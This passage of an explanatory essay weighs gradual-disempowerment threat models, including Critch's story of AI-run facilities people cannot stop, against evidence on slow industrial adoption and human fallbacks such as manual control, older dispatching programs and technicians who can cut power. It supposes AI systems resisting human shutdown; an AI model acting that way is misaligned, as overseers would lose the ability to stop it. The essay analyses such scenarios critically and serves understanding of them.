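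Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, arguing that companies made richer by AI would spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which would weaken any resistance. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI fits both accounts, because it helped companies but the reason was mainly technical. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology itself does, and he includes lock-in among the forces at work.

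Past factory technologies spread slowly. Electric motors took 45 years from their first factory use to reach 78 per cent of capacity, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation. The first industrial robot was installed in 1961, and sixty years later 12 per cent of manufacturing establishments used robots. Work on two valves at Yokkaichi took 18 months, which suggests that learned control could also spread slowly.

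These precedents may be too reassuring. Factories had to be rearranged to benefit fully from electric motors, whereas a plant with a modern DCS can add a learned controller as software. Slow adoption also only delays the change. Electric motors eventually replaced steam engines, and few factories kept a steam engine as a backup.

How easily people can override an AI system depends on what would replace it. On the column, an operator can switch to PID or manual control within minutes. At Level 3, people could not dispatch the thousands of lots in a large chip factory by hand, so the fallback is usually an older program, such as the dispatching rules that GlobalFoundries ran for two decades. A company can keep this fallback available by maintaining the old program. A planning system is harder to remove once it has signed contracts and other companies have scheduled production around its orders.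 Even then, the company can stop placing new orders long before it has settled the existing ones.

Critch's story ends with facilities that people can't stop, which takes more than leverage over setpoints and orders. Someone has to clean the heat exchangers, free stuck valves and replace worn pump seals. Learned maintenance models mostly advise the technicians who do this work, and those technicians can close a valve by hand or cut the power. A production web without people would need robots that could do the technicians' jobs across many different plants, make spare parts and repair one another. An AI system with broad access could cause great damage well before such robots exist, but it couldn't keep an ordinary chemical plant running for long against the wishes of the people who maintain it.
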